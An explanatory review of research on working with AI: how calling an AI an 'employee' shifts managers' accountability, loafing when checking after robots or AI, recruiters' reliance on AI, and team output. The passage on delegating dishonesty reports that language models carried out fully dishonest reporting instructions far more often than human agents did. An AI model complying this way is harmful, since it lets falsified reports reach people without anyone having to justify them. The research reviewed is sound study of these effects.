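Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. Managers in human resources got job descriptions, and those in finance got budgets. The researchers told some managers that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool, and told others that the drafts came from an employee under their supervision, either an AI named "ALEX-3" or a human named "Alex". The documents were the same in each case.

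The main measure of accuracy combines recall, the share of the errors that a manager caught, with precision, the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The table shows how the "AI employee" label changed the results, in percentage points, compared with the "AI tool" label. The figures in brackets are the averages for the "AI tool" group.

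| Outcome | All managers | No AI agents on the company's chart | AI agents on the company's chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the review (F1) | −0.4 (48) | +1.5 (49) | −6.9 (44) |
| Errors caught (recall) | −0.4 (41) | +1.5 (42) | −7.1 (37) |
| Asked for a second review when it could cost them | +2.6 (46) | −3.1 (45) | +22.1 (50) |
| Accountability assigned to oneself | −1.7 (59) | +0.5 (62) | −9.3 (51) |
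| Accountability assigned to the AI | +3.2 (14) | +1.7 (12) | +8.4 (19) |

Across all managers, the label made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. The drop in accuracy occurred among managers whose companies already list AI agents on their charts. These managers make up roughly a quarter of the total, so their drop almost disappears in the average:

$$0.23 \times (-7.1) + 0.77 \times 1.5 \approx -0.5$$

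Press accounts of the experiment disagree because some don't mention that the differences were small overall but larger among managers whose companies already had AI employees. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, wrote that people who reviewed the AI employee's work found fewer errors, as if this were true of everyone. BCG's *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) puts the drop at 18%, also without mentioning the subgroup. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, correctly reports the small overall differences and a 16% drop in this subgroup. But he calls it a drop in "monitoring intensity", though the experiment measured how accurately managers reviewed the documents, not how hard they tried.

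The two percentages probably describe different measures in the same subgroup. Accuracy fell by 6.9 points from 44, a 16% drop. The share of errors caught fell by 7.1 points from 37, a drop of about 19%, which is close to BCG's figure.

The subgroup result deserves caution. If the subgroup's share stayed at 23%, it had about 190 managers, or just over 60 for each label. The label's effect on accuracy differed between the two kinds of company by 8.4 points (standard error 3.9), which is significant at the 5% level, but not by much. For second reviews, the difference was 25 points (standard error 8.7), which is much stronger evidence. The evidence for a shift of accountability is the weakest of the three. The effect on managers' own share differed by 9.8 points and the effect on the AI's share by 6.7, and neither difference was significant at the 5% level.

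Wiles and colleagues think that the label matters only where it is credible. A manager who has never come across an AI employee may see ALEX-3 as ordinary software. But the researchers did not decide which companies put AI on their organizational charts. Those companies are larger, more often in technology and more enthusiastic about AI, and more of the managers who responded from them were of lower rank. The researchers checked managers' AI use, industry and company size and found that none of these reproduced the pattern, but something they did not check could still explain it.

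The conditions also differed in more than the label. In the version for finance managers, they had "recently started using" the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. People may reasonably check a new tool more carefully than a system they have had for six months. The human Alex had also been there for six months and did not cause a similar drop, which counts against this explanation, but people may judge experience differently in software and in a new recruit. The "AI tool" text also presented the manager as the author, saying that the manager had used the tool to draft the documents. The experiment therefore tested a whole role, including a name, a history and a place on the chart.

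In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles explained the result using a spreadsheet as an example. People who find a mistake in their spreadsheet think they made it, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might eventually decide Steve had made it. One manager the researchers interviewed similarly said of an AI's error, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology."

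Wiles and colleagues call the result an "accountability wedge". Managers assign some responsibility to the AI, but the consequences still fall on people. The experiment measured only the managers' opinions of who was accountable. The managers did not have to defend their reviews to anyone, so the experiment provides little evidence of how they would behave if they expected a superior to ask why they had missed an error.

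### Passing the work on

Matthew Kropp of BCG, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg that the requests for a second review amount to "passing the buck", but they can also be read more kindly. Almost all managers asked for another review when it was free. In the version behind the table, asking earned them money if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost them money if they had caught most of them. The typical manager caught well under half, so asking was usually the right choice.

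Wiles and colleagues also measured how often managers' requests for help matched their performance. In companies with AI agents on the org chart, the "AI employee" label raised that figure by about 17 points. These managers checked work less well but were better at recognising when they needed help. Worse checking may itself explain part of the improvement, because a manager who catches fewer errors is more often right to ask for help.

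A rough calculation shows when the extra reviews would make up for the missed errors. Suppose that managers ask for a second review independently of how well they did, and that a second reviewer catches 37% of the remaining errors, as the managers in these companies did with the "AI tool" label. The share of errors that somebody catches is then

$$\text{AI tool: } 0.37 + 0.63 \times 0.50 \times 0.37 \approx 0.49$$

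$$\text{AI employee: } 0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.72 \times 0.37 \approx 0.49$$

The final quality is the same, but the company pays for 22 more reviews per 100 managers. If the second reviewer also sees the "AI employee" label and catches only 30%, the total caught falls to about 45%. So the benefit of a second review depends on whether the second reviewer sees the work as their own responsibility to check or, like the manager, as ALEX-3's responsibility.

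The experiment also compared an AI with a human doing the same work, much as the bank studies did. On average, managers assigned 57% of the accountability to themselves when ALEX-3 had drafted the documents and 56% when Alex had, so they showed almost none of the extra human responsibility that Nyilasy and colleagues found. A manager is expected to answer for subordinates of any kind, unlike someone sharing a task with an equal. The managers also reviewed documents before any harm had occurred, while participants in the bank studies were looking for someone to hold responsible afterwards.

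Some reported effects of the "AI employee" label are correlations from the survey. Rogelberg wrote that people in the "AI employee" group worried more about losing their jobs and had less trust in how their company would use AI. In the March draft, the label had no significant effect on worry about job security. Managers whose leaders described AI as a teammate or employee did report more worry and less trust, but this may be because companies that describe AI this way are also the most likely to cut staff.

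### Why a label might shift responsibility

If people keep responsibility because an AI seems to lack autonomy, they should keep less of it when a label makes the AI seem more autonomous. *What's in a Name?* (2026), published in *Human Factors*, tested whether labels can make an AI seem more autonomous. It measured a closely related concept, perceived agency, which is how far people think the AI can set goals, plan and act for reasons.

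In one experiment, 505 students imagined a new AI joining their team, which the researchers called either a "tool" or a "teammate". Students who read "teammate" thought the AI had more agency and more capacity for conscious experience. An earlier experiment with 485 students compared "teammate" with "support". The effect on agency was smaller (4.68 against 4.35 on a seven-point scale) and just missed significance (*p* = 0.062). The choice between these two words made no difference for a human newcomer.

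The "teammate" label had mixed effects on whether the students wanted to work with the AI. It led them to see more agency in the AI, which was associated with a stronger intention to interact with it (an indirect effect of +0.13). But among students who saw the same levels of agency and experience in the AI, those who had read "teammate" were less willing to interact with it (−0.35). Students' expectations of how useful and easy to work with the AI would be showed the same pattern. People may have found it odd or a little presumptuous for a company to call software their teammate. The researchers also surveyed 751 employees who used AI at least weekly, and those who saw it as a teammate of their own accord accepted it more.

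The experiments support only the first step, that calling an AI a "teammate" affects how much agency people perceive in it. The students read a scenario and answered questions, but had no work to check and no error to answer for, so the experiments don't show whether perceived agency then makes people take less responsibility. A manager therefore can't conclude from them that the word does nothing worse than sometimes irritate people.

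*Data for "The Teammate Trap"* (Nosratabadi, 2026) describes two studies designed to test that next step by measuring social loafing. In one, 400 people screened venture-capital proposals with an AI presented as either an analytical tool or a collaborative teammate. The analysis examines whether perceived AI agency explains any loafing, and whether the effect depends on how subjective the task is. In the other, 400 people moderated online content. The researcher again varied the label but also gave people either low or high accountability, which makes this one of the few experiments here to vary accountability.

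According to the description of the data, the content-moderation study replicated the main effect of the first study. The description gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear whether the "teammate" label reduces effort a little or a lot.

To show that accountability is a remedy for the label, it is not enough to find that accountable people work harder. They might do so equally with a tool and with a teammate, and the label would then do as much damage as before. The test is whether accountability narrows the gap between the two labels:

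$$(\text{loafing}_{\text{teammate}} - \text{loafing}_{\text{tool}})_{\text{low}} - (\text{loafing}_{\text{teammate}} - \text{loafing}_{\text{tool}})_{\text{high}}$$

With 400 people, it is hard to measure how much accountability narrows the gap. If 100 of them are in each of the four conditions, the standard error is about 0.1 standard deviations for the overall effect of the label and 0.2 for the narrowing of the gap. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a label effect of 0.28 standard deviations, but accountability would have to narrow the gap by 0.56 for the same chance of detection. If the label's effect is moderate, the study could easily miss the effect of accountability even if it closes the gap completely.

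### Delegating the dishonest part

In the cases so far, people failed to catch mistakes they did not want. Sharing a task with an AI might also make it easier for people to do something they know is wrong. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) uses the term "moral outsourcing" for decision-makers leaving ethical and legal responsibility to an AI because it seems objective. Psychologists also speak of "moral distance", the sense of being far removed from a wrong one helped cause.

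In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues ran a series of experiments to test whether people are more dishonest when they delegate a task to AI. In the main task, people saw the results of die rolls and earned more money for reporting higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. Some reported the numbers themselves, while others had a machine report them. The researchers varied how people could instruct the machine.

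One group wrote explicit rules for what the machine should report for each roll, so anyone who cheated had to spell out the lie. Another group chose example data for the machine to learn from, and a third only set a goal on a dial between accuracy and profit. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about three-quarters of those who wrote rules and fewer than one in five of those who only set a goal.

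The comparison between rules and goals is the most informative because a machine did the reporting in both cases, but the two differed in how plainly people had to ask for the lie. An employer who tells an AI to "maximise revenue" can hope for misleading advertisements without requesting them. Some participants may have turned the dial towards profit without realising that this meant false reports, in which case the low figure partly reflects carelessness. The effect also appeared when people could choose whether to delegate.

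The researchers then had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human agent or a large language model. People did not consistently ask the machine to cheat more often than the human, so the experiments do not show that people always become less honest with an AI. The language models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than the human agents did. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often.

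Each of these experiments involved one person instructing one agent, so none of them shows how a team would behave. But a human subordinate who refuses to falsify a report makes the manager either drop the request or defend it to someone. If an AI complies instead, the false report can go out without anyone having to justify it.

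## Reduced effort and loss of attention to the result

Most bad work happens because someone got bored, ran short of time or assumed a colleague had already checked it, not because anyone was dishonest. Social loafing, in which people put in less effort because others share the task, occurs even in teams of two. An AI that does much of the work gives people a similar reason to ease off. People may also work hard with an AI and still not know whether the result is right.

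### When effort stops paying

Steve Karau and Kip Williams developed the Collective Effort Model to explain how hard people work on group tasks, according to SIU (2020), the university where Karau teaches. Under the model, people work hard in a group only if they expect their effort to improve their own performance, their performance to improve the group's, and the group's result to bring them something they value, such as money, praise or pride.

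A reliable AI mainly weakens the expectation that one's own performance will affect the group's. Suppose a proofreader finds 80% of the errors in a text when reading carefully and 40% when skimming. In a text with 100 errors, careful reading removes 40 more errors than skimming. Now an AI reads the text first and removes 95 of the 100. Careful reading removes four of the remaining five and skimming removes two, so the extra care is worth two errors instead of 40. If the AI catches a share *a* of the errors, and the person catches a share *c* of whatever remains, then

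$$\text{gain from careful checking} = (1-a)\,(c_{\text{careful}} - c_{\text{skimming}})$$

Careful reading now makes less difference to the result, though the proofreader is as skilled as before and a clean text is just as valuable. It may still be worth the effort if the two errors are in the dosage instructions for a drug, where each one matters a great deal. But the proofreader has to know how much they matter, and someone who never sees what happens to the text has only the AI's good record to go by.

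### Checking circuit boards after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether people loaf when their partner is a robot. Citing Karau and Williams, they note that people in human teams loaf more when nobody can assess their individual contribution, when the task seems unimportant, when a colleague performs well, and when members duplicate each other's work. At least the last two conditions apply to someone who double-checks a good machine.

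An earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey showed the problem in human pairs who checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. Once the second checkers saw that their partners made almost no mistakes, they checked less often and missed more defects than people who worked alone.

In the robot experiment, Cymek and colleagues recruited 44 students and analysed the results of 42, excluding one who regularly worked with electronics and one who had misunderstood the task. Everyone searched the same 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults, in four blocks of 80 images with 24 defects each. The software blurred each image except for a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a person had uncovered and how long they took.

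One group worked alone. The other received boards that a robot arm called Panda had supposedly inspected first, with a red mark around each defect it had found. The robot had no software for detecting defects, and the researchers had prepared the marks, but participants had watched it scan some boards and could hear it moving behind a partition. The marks covered every defect in the first three blocks but missed five in the last, so they covered 91 of 96 defects overall (94.8%). Participants worked for about 90 minutes and got no feedback.

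People who worked alone found an average of 4.23 of the five defects that the robot missed, while people who worked after the robot found 3.30. Yet the two groups seemed to have worked equally hard. Both uncovered around 90% of each image and took about 19 seconds per image at first and 11 seconds by the end. Both said they had put in a lot of effort, done a very good job and felt responsible for the task.

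Cymek and colleagues suggest that people in the robot group still moved the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what it uncovered. They cite an earlier study of an automated assistant, in which people called up the information that would have revealed an error, failed to notice the error, and could not say afterwards what that information was. If this explanation is right, an employer who monitors how long staff spend on each check will not see the problem.

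However, the evidence that effort stayed the same is weak. With only about 20 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences. The statistical tests of search time and search area also left out the last block, the only one in which the robot made mistakes, though average search times in that block looked similar too. The difference in defects found is also less certain than the reported *p* = 0.029 suggests, because that figure appears to come from a one-sided test of whether the robot group found fewer defects. A two-sided test would give roughly 0.07.

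Besides loafing, the rarity of unmarked defects could also explain this result. People who worked alone found defects throughout the session, on about a quarter of the boards, while people in the robot group saw no unmarked defect on the first 240 boards. People who search for something very rare tend to miss it when it appears. That could happen to anyone who inspects nearly perfect products, with or without a partner. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding a group that works alone on boards with equally few defects.

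Another experiment from the same line of research produced the opposite pattern to the first, in which performance fell but reported effort did not. Onnasch and Panayotidis had people fill gift bags with cotton balls alone, with another person or with a robot. People tended to report the least effort when they worked with the robot, though the difference was slight, and they filled as many bags and made no more mistakes. Inattention is less likely to cause mistakes in this task because a wrong number of balls is obvious, whereas a person can look straight at a hairline crack and not see it.

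### What the second check is still worth

In the circuit-board results, the robot alone missed 5 of 96 defects. The person then caught 66% of those (3.30 of 5), so roughly 1.7 defects got past both. Someone as attentive as the people who worked alone would have caught about 85% (4.23 of 5), leaving roughly 0.8.

$$\text{Robot alone: } \frac{5}{96} \approx 5.2\%$$

$$\text{Robot, then the person as observed: } 0.052 \times (1-0.66) \approx 1.8\%$$

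$$\text{Robot, then a fully attentive person: } 0.052 \times (1-0.846) \approx 0.8\%$$

Out of 10,000 defects, the robot alone would miss about 520, and the robot and a person together about 180. People working alone missed roughly a fifth of all defects, or about 2,000 in 10,000. The combination is far better than either alone, even with the lapse in attention. But a manager who assumed that inspectors do as well after the robot as they do alone would expect only 80 defects to get through, less than half the estimated 180. These figures are rough because they rest on five defects in a single block of images.

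The second check also finds few defects for the time it takes. Participants in both groups spent about 75 minutes searching. In that time, people working alone found around 77 defects, or about one a minute, while people working after the robot added 3.3 to what it had found, or one every 23 minutes. Those extra defects would justify the time if the product were a pacemaker, but might not if it were a toy.

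If a machine misses a share *m* of the defects and the person catches a share *c* of those, then a share *m*(1 − *c*) of all defects gets through. Better machines lower *m*, but people may respond by paying less attention, which lowers *c*. If the manufacturer buys a robot that misses half as many defects, 2.6% instead of 5.2%, more defects will get through only if the person's catch rate drops from 66% to below about 32%.

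### Better AI and less careful recruiters

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), argues that such a reversal can happen. In his model, a recruiter has to decide whether each applicant is suitable, and an AI sends a signal *s* between 0 and 1. The more precise the AI, the closer *s* tends to be to 1 for suitable applicants and to 0 for unsuitable ones. A number *a* measures this precision, from 1 for a useless AI upwards. If half of all applicants are suitable, the recruiter who sees the signal should believe that

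$$P(\text{suitable}\mid s) = \frac{s^{a-1}}{s^{a-1} + (1-s)^{a-1}}$$

The recruiter can now follow the signal or study the application. Studying it always reveals the right decision but takes effort *C*, on a scale where a right decision is worth 1. Studying the application is worthwhile only if the signal leaves enough doubt, with the probability above between *C* and 1 − *C*. A more precise AI leaves less doubt, so the recruiter studies fewer applications and accepts more of the AI's errors without checking them.

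The table shows the results for an invented effort cost of 0.2. At that cost, the recruiter studies an application whenever the chance of error given the signal is more than one in five.

| How often the AI alone is right | Applications the recruiter studies | Wrong decisions by the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 100% | 0% |
| 65% | 90% | 1.4% |
| 75% | 60% | 4.0% |
| 88% | 26% | 3.7% |
| 94% | 12% | 2.2% |
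| 98% | 3% | 0.6% |

A recruiter makes more wrong decisions with an AI that is right 75% of the time than with one that is right 65% of the time, because with the more accurate AI they stop studying almost a third of the applications. Beyond a certain point, the AI's greater accuracy makes up for the lost effort. The recruiter's choice is sensible at every stage, because saving effort matters more to them than avoiding the errors. The employer, who cares about the errors but doesn't have to make the effort, may disagree.

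The model exaggerates the danger by assuming that effort always leads to the right decision. A recruiter with a useless AI then makes perfect decisions, because the recruiter has to do all the work. Dell'Acqua says that he made this assumption to keep the mathematics simple and that the tension would remain without it. If effort improved decisions less, though, people would do less harm by stopping.

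He tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters hired through a freelance platform. He paid them their usual hourly rates, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter judged 44 job applications and selected the people with enough mathematical ability for a software job. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each judgment had a right answer. Recruiters had either no AI or an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. The instructions stated how accurate the AI was. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback, and the last 32 counted.

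The table shows the average score for recruiters without AI and, for those with AI, that average plus the AI's estimated effect. The score combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| AI | Right decisions | Score | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| Right 75% of the time | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| Right 85% of the time | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
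| Always right | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the worse AI did slightly better than those with the better one. The gap in the share of correct decisions was one percentage point, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). The gap on the score that included confidence was borderline significant (*p* = 0.06, or 0.05 with extra controls).

The difference in time is much clearer, but it does not quite fit the paper's title. Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, and so did those whose AI was always right. Only the recruiters with the worse AI seem to have changed their behaviour, taking ten seconds longer. They may have become more alert. They may also have disagreed with the AI more often and needed time to decide what to do, since they followed it only about 53% of the time, compared with 74% for the better AI. They did not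 open significantly more sections of the applications than the other groups.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, disputes that lack of attention was the recruiters' main problem. Recruiters who used the better AI were right 74% of the time, but would have been right 85% of the time if they had always accepted its answers. The evidence is even stronger for the recruiters whose AI was always right. They had read that it was correct in more than 99% of cases, yet they wrongly overruled it on about 15% of applications.

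Collins also notes that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. They described the 85% AI as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the 75% AI as performing "well" with "some mistakes". This wording may have affected how closely people checked. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time.

Accounts of the study tend to be more dramatic than its results. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI, but the study's estimates show the recruiters with high-quality AI doing slightly better. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking". Dell'Acqua's own abstract reports that recruiters with the worse AI learned to work with it and improved.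 In the scored part of the task, however, their advantage over recruiters without AI was almost the same in both halves (0.30 points).

The experiment is still a useful early demonstration that people adjust their effort to what they believe about an AI, but it does not show that a company should buy a worse one. Recruiters using the 75% AI spent ten seconds longer on each application than those working without AI, an increase of 50%, and were no more accurate than the AI itself.

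### Groups in which people kept working

In the circuit-board and recruiter experiments, one person checked or judged cases that a machine had already dealt with. Studies of AI in group discussions and creative work have not found a general drop in effort.

*Idle Minds* (Elshan, De Vreede and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of experiments on whether people loaf when an AI is on their team. The effect varied with how strongly people perceived the AI's presence and how confident they were in their own knowledge. The role of confidence fits the Collective Effort Model, in which people make an effort only if they believe it will improve their own performance. Someone who thinks they know nothing about the subject has little reason to try, whatever the AI does.

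In the brainstorming study by Matussek and colleagues, some participants left work to the chatbot, but most used it to extend and refine their own ideas. The researchers conclude that AI does not inherently increase loafing. The study is too small to rule out a moderate drop in effort, but it shows that people do not automatically make less effort when an AI joins them.

The type of task may explain much of the contrast. A person who inspects after a robot repeats the robot's search and usually finds nothing new. In a brainstorm, even if the AI has already supplied many ideas, a person can still add new ones, so their effort still affects the result. No experiment here compared the two kinds of task. If this explanation is right, loafing should be most common where an organisation uses people as a backup for a good AI, which is also where it depends on them to catch rare errors.

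*Collaborating with AI Agents*, a field experiment in which people made advertisements, gives a further reason to doubt that people generally loaf when working with an AI. Each person who worked with an AI agent submitted about 5.8 ads, compared with 3.9 for each person who worked with another human. But the AI produced some of that output, so the number of ads alone cannot show whether people worked harder or less hard overall. People with an AI made about 640 direct edits to the text, compared with about 1,680 for people with a human partner, but they made somewhat more edits to images, so they had partly moved their effort from text to images.

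How an AI appears on the screen may also affect how much effort people make. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) describes discussions between two people and an AI agent in three layouts that gave the agent different degrees of social prominence. In each pair, one person had strong preferences about the decision and the other had more flexible ones. Participants with strong preferences reported less loafing in the "Roundtable" layout than in the other two, while those with flexible preferences reported no difference. The result is fragile because the overall test for the strong-preference group has a reported *p* of 0.046, but its test statistic (5.76 with two degrees of freedom) corresponds to about 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

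*Beyond anthropomorphism*, which reports three studies of human-AI teams, found that social presence, the sense of being with someone rather than something, was associated with motivation to contribute. People may work harder for a partner who seems real, but it is equally possible that people who are already keen on the task are more inclined to treat the AI as a partner. The "Teammate Trap" experiments on labels test whether people instead make less effort when an AI seems like a teammate.

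In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues extend the idea of loafing to people who mindlessly follow an AI's recommendations because they are reluctant to think them through. The term "algorithmic loafing" is useful because it draws attention to motive. But to an observer, a person who is unwilling to make the effort to check looks the same as one who checked and was convinced, or one who would not know how to check.

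### Finished work that its authors did not understand

A person can work busily with an AI for a whole session and still lose sight of whether the result is right. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, the most detailed October 2026 study of AI agents at work considered here. They asked 20 professionals at a large technology company, five each from data science, design, product management and software engineering, to think aloud while working with an AI agent. Each had 30 minutes for a task that the company had once given applicants for a data science job several days to complete.

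The task was to build a program that predicts which employees will leave a company. The instructions stated that the data did not record who had left, so participants had to find a reasonable substitute. When the researchers simply gave an AI agent the task description, it made a mistake called label leakage. For example, if an analyst counts everyone whose meeting hours have fallen sharply as having "left", and then trains a program to predict who "left" from their meeting hours, the program will be almost perfectly accurate. But it will only have learned the analyst's rule, not how to predict who will really resign.

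Of the 20 participants, 15 handed in a notebook (a document that combines code, results and explanation) with a trained model. Eleven of those notebooks contained label leakage, and none of the 11 participants noticed. Expertise did little to prevent this mistake. Among the 15, four of the six participants with strong data science skills made it, compared with seven of the nine without them.

Ma and colleagues rated how much of the work each participant kept rather than delegated, how complete and valid the notebook was, and how well the participant could explain it afterwards. The more people delegated, the more complete their notebooks were (correlation 0.59) and the less they understood them (−0.73). The seven participants with the best understanding had completed an average of 30% of the required work, compared with 76% for the 11 with the poorest understanding. Two designers produced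 complete notebooks but scored zero on understanding. They had not realised that the data didn't include the outcome they were predicting, although the instructions said so.

The abstract adds that people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker. Participants who left model building to the AI averaged 52% on validity, compared with 62% for those who steered it by hand. A closely related comparison, between people who understood their work well (62%) and people who did not (51%), was not statistically significant. People who delegate might also be expected to produce more flawed models because they finish more models, while someone still exploring the data after 30 minutes has not yet built one that could be flawed.

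Some participants deliberately chose not to check the AI's work. One experienced data scientist handed everything to a team of AI subagents and explained, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code." The subagents took longer than expected, and time ran out before the participant could review the result. Choosing not to check is disengagement in the sense used here. Another participant, a designer with little trust in AI, read the output carefully but said, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues." The designer was uneasy throughout and rated their own success at one out of five. They still cared about the result but had no means of judging it.

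The two cases call for different remedies, since urging the designer to pay more attention would not help. Asking the AI to check its own work did not help either. One participant had several agents criticise each other, and another asked the AI whether the notebook met all the requirements. Both ended up with complete notebooks without discovering the leak.

In a further exercise, participants reviewed a flawed analysis without any AI. More than half noticed most of the errors that were plain from the text, but hardly anyone caught those that required checking a claim against the numbers behind it. Nobody objected when the analysis reported correlations of about −0.005, which is practically zero, and then explained what a negative correlation would mean. So part of the problem exists even without AI. People read for whether a document makes sense, and AI agents produce documents that make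 sense very quickly.

A colleague who receives such a notebook will find it hard to tell how far to rely on it. Participants who had trusted AI more before the session ended up more confident in their work (correlation 0.68), but their notebooks were no more complete or valid. Seven of the 12 people without data science skills kept less control than they had predicted, and none kept more. A colleague therefore can't learn much from the author's confidence or account of supervising the AI. The colleague has to do the checking that the author skipped, without having seen how the work was done.

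These findings come from 20 people at one company, with one task, one AI agent and a tight time limit, and Ma and colleagues present them as a source of hypotheses. Participants also worked without colleagues and would never have to use the model. One designer said they would not leave such a task to the AI in one go if they had to present the result to leadership and answer for it. However, the pattern agrees with an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, described in *Who Thinks First?* (2026), in which knowledge workers with AI were more likely to give incorrect solutions on a task beyond the AI's abilities.

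### Checking for the wrong things

People who delegate work to an AI often check the result, but not for whether it serves its purpose. Ren and Cho (2026), in *Delegating Before Learning*, interviewed 12 students about using AI for academic messages. The students delegated most when they felt the most pressure to sound professional, as in emails to instructors. They then checked whether the text looked AI-generated and whether it sounded like them. An email can pass both checks and still not tell the instructor what the student needs.

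Ren and Cho compared how students write such an email when they delegate the most to AI with a model of how people write unaided. They conclude that the student no longer writes for the particular recipient or gets the practice that builds writing skill. If the email works, the student gains confidence in using the AI, not in writing. The comparison relies on 12 students' accounts, and nobody measured whether their writing got worse. But it suggests how disengagement could sustain itself, because people who never find out they can do a task have less reason to attempt it next time.

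People may also notice that they are less motivated. *The Silent Impact of AI* concludes that AI systems can make work more efficient while reducing intrinsic engagement, the satisfaction of doing the work for its own sake. This probably depends on what the AI leaves for people to do. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues of workers whose employer had introduced AI. Those who felt that the AI complemented their effort worked harder afterwards, while those who felt that it replaced their effort did not. The belief may not have caused the extra effort, since people who enjoy their work may be quicker to see an AI as a complement.

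Loss of skill would do more lasting damage than boredom. According to the Collective Effort Model, people try only if they expect effort to improve their performance. Someone who can no longer recognise a bad result cannot expect that, however much they want to do well. To show that AI causes this loss, researchers have to test long-term AI users while they work without it, and compare them with people who did not use AI.

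The medical studies that *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites examine how doctors judge cases while they have AI advice, not what they can still do without it. Jussupow and colleagues found that doctors who received wrong AI advice misdiagnosed more cases than doctors who received no advice, among both novices and experienced radiologists. The doctors had often failed to monitor their own reasoning or the system's. Abdel-Karim and colleagues found that physicians reflected more critically when the system contradicted them and more shallowly when it agreed. Doctors are therefore least likely to reconsider a mistake when the AI has made the same one.

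## Output of teams with an AI member

Distrust, silence and carelessness matter to an employer mainly if they make the work worse. Four experiments measured the output of whole teams with an AI member, and the results seem to conflict. Teams did worse in a video game and in a simulated spacecraft, but people developing consumer products did better with AI. In an advertising experiment, output rose or fell depending on whether one counts advertisements per person or per team.

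### A strong player that weakened its team

Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025), in *Super Mario Meets AI*, studied what happens when an AI replaces one member of a team. They had 110 two-person teams play a Nintendo game in which players have one minute to fetch ingredients for a recipe. Each team shared a screen with a second team and had to avoid bumping into its characters. The researchers treated the two teams together as a small firm. After six rounds, they replaced one member of some teams with the game's built-in computer player. The teams then played six more rounds.

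In rounds played alone, the AI collected an average of 7.5 ingredients and people collected 6.4, Bruce Kogut told Harvard Business Review in 2024. Only 3% of the people outperformed it. Yet in the first round after an AI replaced one member of some teams, those teams collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that had kept both members. The gap halved over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last round.

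Over the six rounds, a team with an AI collected about three fewer ingredients than a team of two people. Two average people would collect about 77 in that time if each did as well as they had alone, so the loss was roughly 4%. On the same assumption, a person and the AI should have collected 13.9 ingredients a round, almost 9% more than the 12.8 for two people. The assumption is generous because it ignores that four characters playing at once get in each other's way. Still, the teams with an AI had only drawn level by the end of the game, so they had apparently gained nothing from their stronger player.

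In the first round after one team received an AI, both that team and the all-human team playing beside it did worse. Kogut says the two teams contributed equally to their firm's drop in performance.

Output fell most among weaker players. Teams of very good players collected slightly more ingredients after gaining an AI, so Kogut advises companies to pair AI with their most skilled workers first.

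The surveys were less favourable to the AI than the final scores were. Trust and effort fell after the AI joined, and 84% of respondents preferred to play with their human teammates, although the whole team earned a bonus for doing well. Columbia Business School reports that participants were suspicious of the AI and grew more suspicious after playing with it.

### Lost routines or lost trust

Kogut gives two explanations in the same interview. The first is that the AI made teams less sociable, which reduced motivation, effort and trust. The second is that changing a team's members disrupts the routines they use to coordinate, such as an unspoken habit that one player always goes to the left of the table.

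A loss of routines fits the timing of the drop better, because the drop came immediately and faded within six minutes of play. According to Columbia, people became worse at anticipating one another's movements and collided more often. Neighbouring teams also did worse, although they had no AI partners.

Distrust remained at the end, after the difference in output had disappeared, but it could still be a cause. If the AI collects 7.5 ingredients and the pair only matches two people at 12.8, the human is contributing about 5.3 instead of 6.4. Collisions could explain some of that shortfall, but so could reduced effort. Routines probably explain the sudden drop in output and the recovery, while reduced effort may explain why teams with an AI never outperformed human pairs.

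Any newcomer disrupts a team, as Dell'Acqua points out in Dropbox's *What happens when AI joins your team?* (2025). The 8% drop is measured against teams that kept both members, so it includes whatever disruption a new human player would also have caused. Perkowski, Dell'Acqua and Kogut (2019) anticipated this problem in *Pre-Analysis Plan for “AI, Organizations, and Tacit Knowledge”*, where they proposed giving some teams a new human member instead of an AI. The working-paper abstract of *Super Mario Meets AI* confirms that they randomised both treatments. When Harvard Business Review asked whether disruption alone could explain the result, Kogut replied that only the AI had disturbed the neighbouring teams. He gave no figure for how much a new human hurt the performance of the team that received one.

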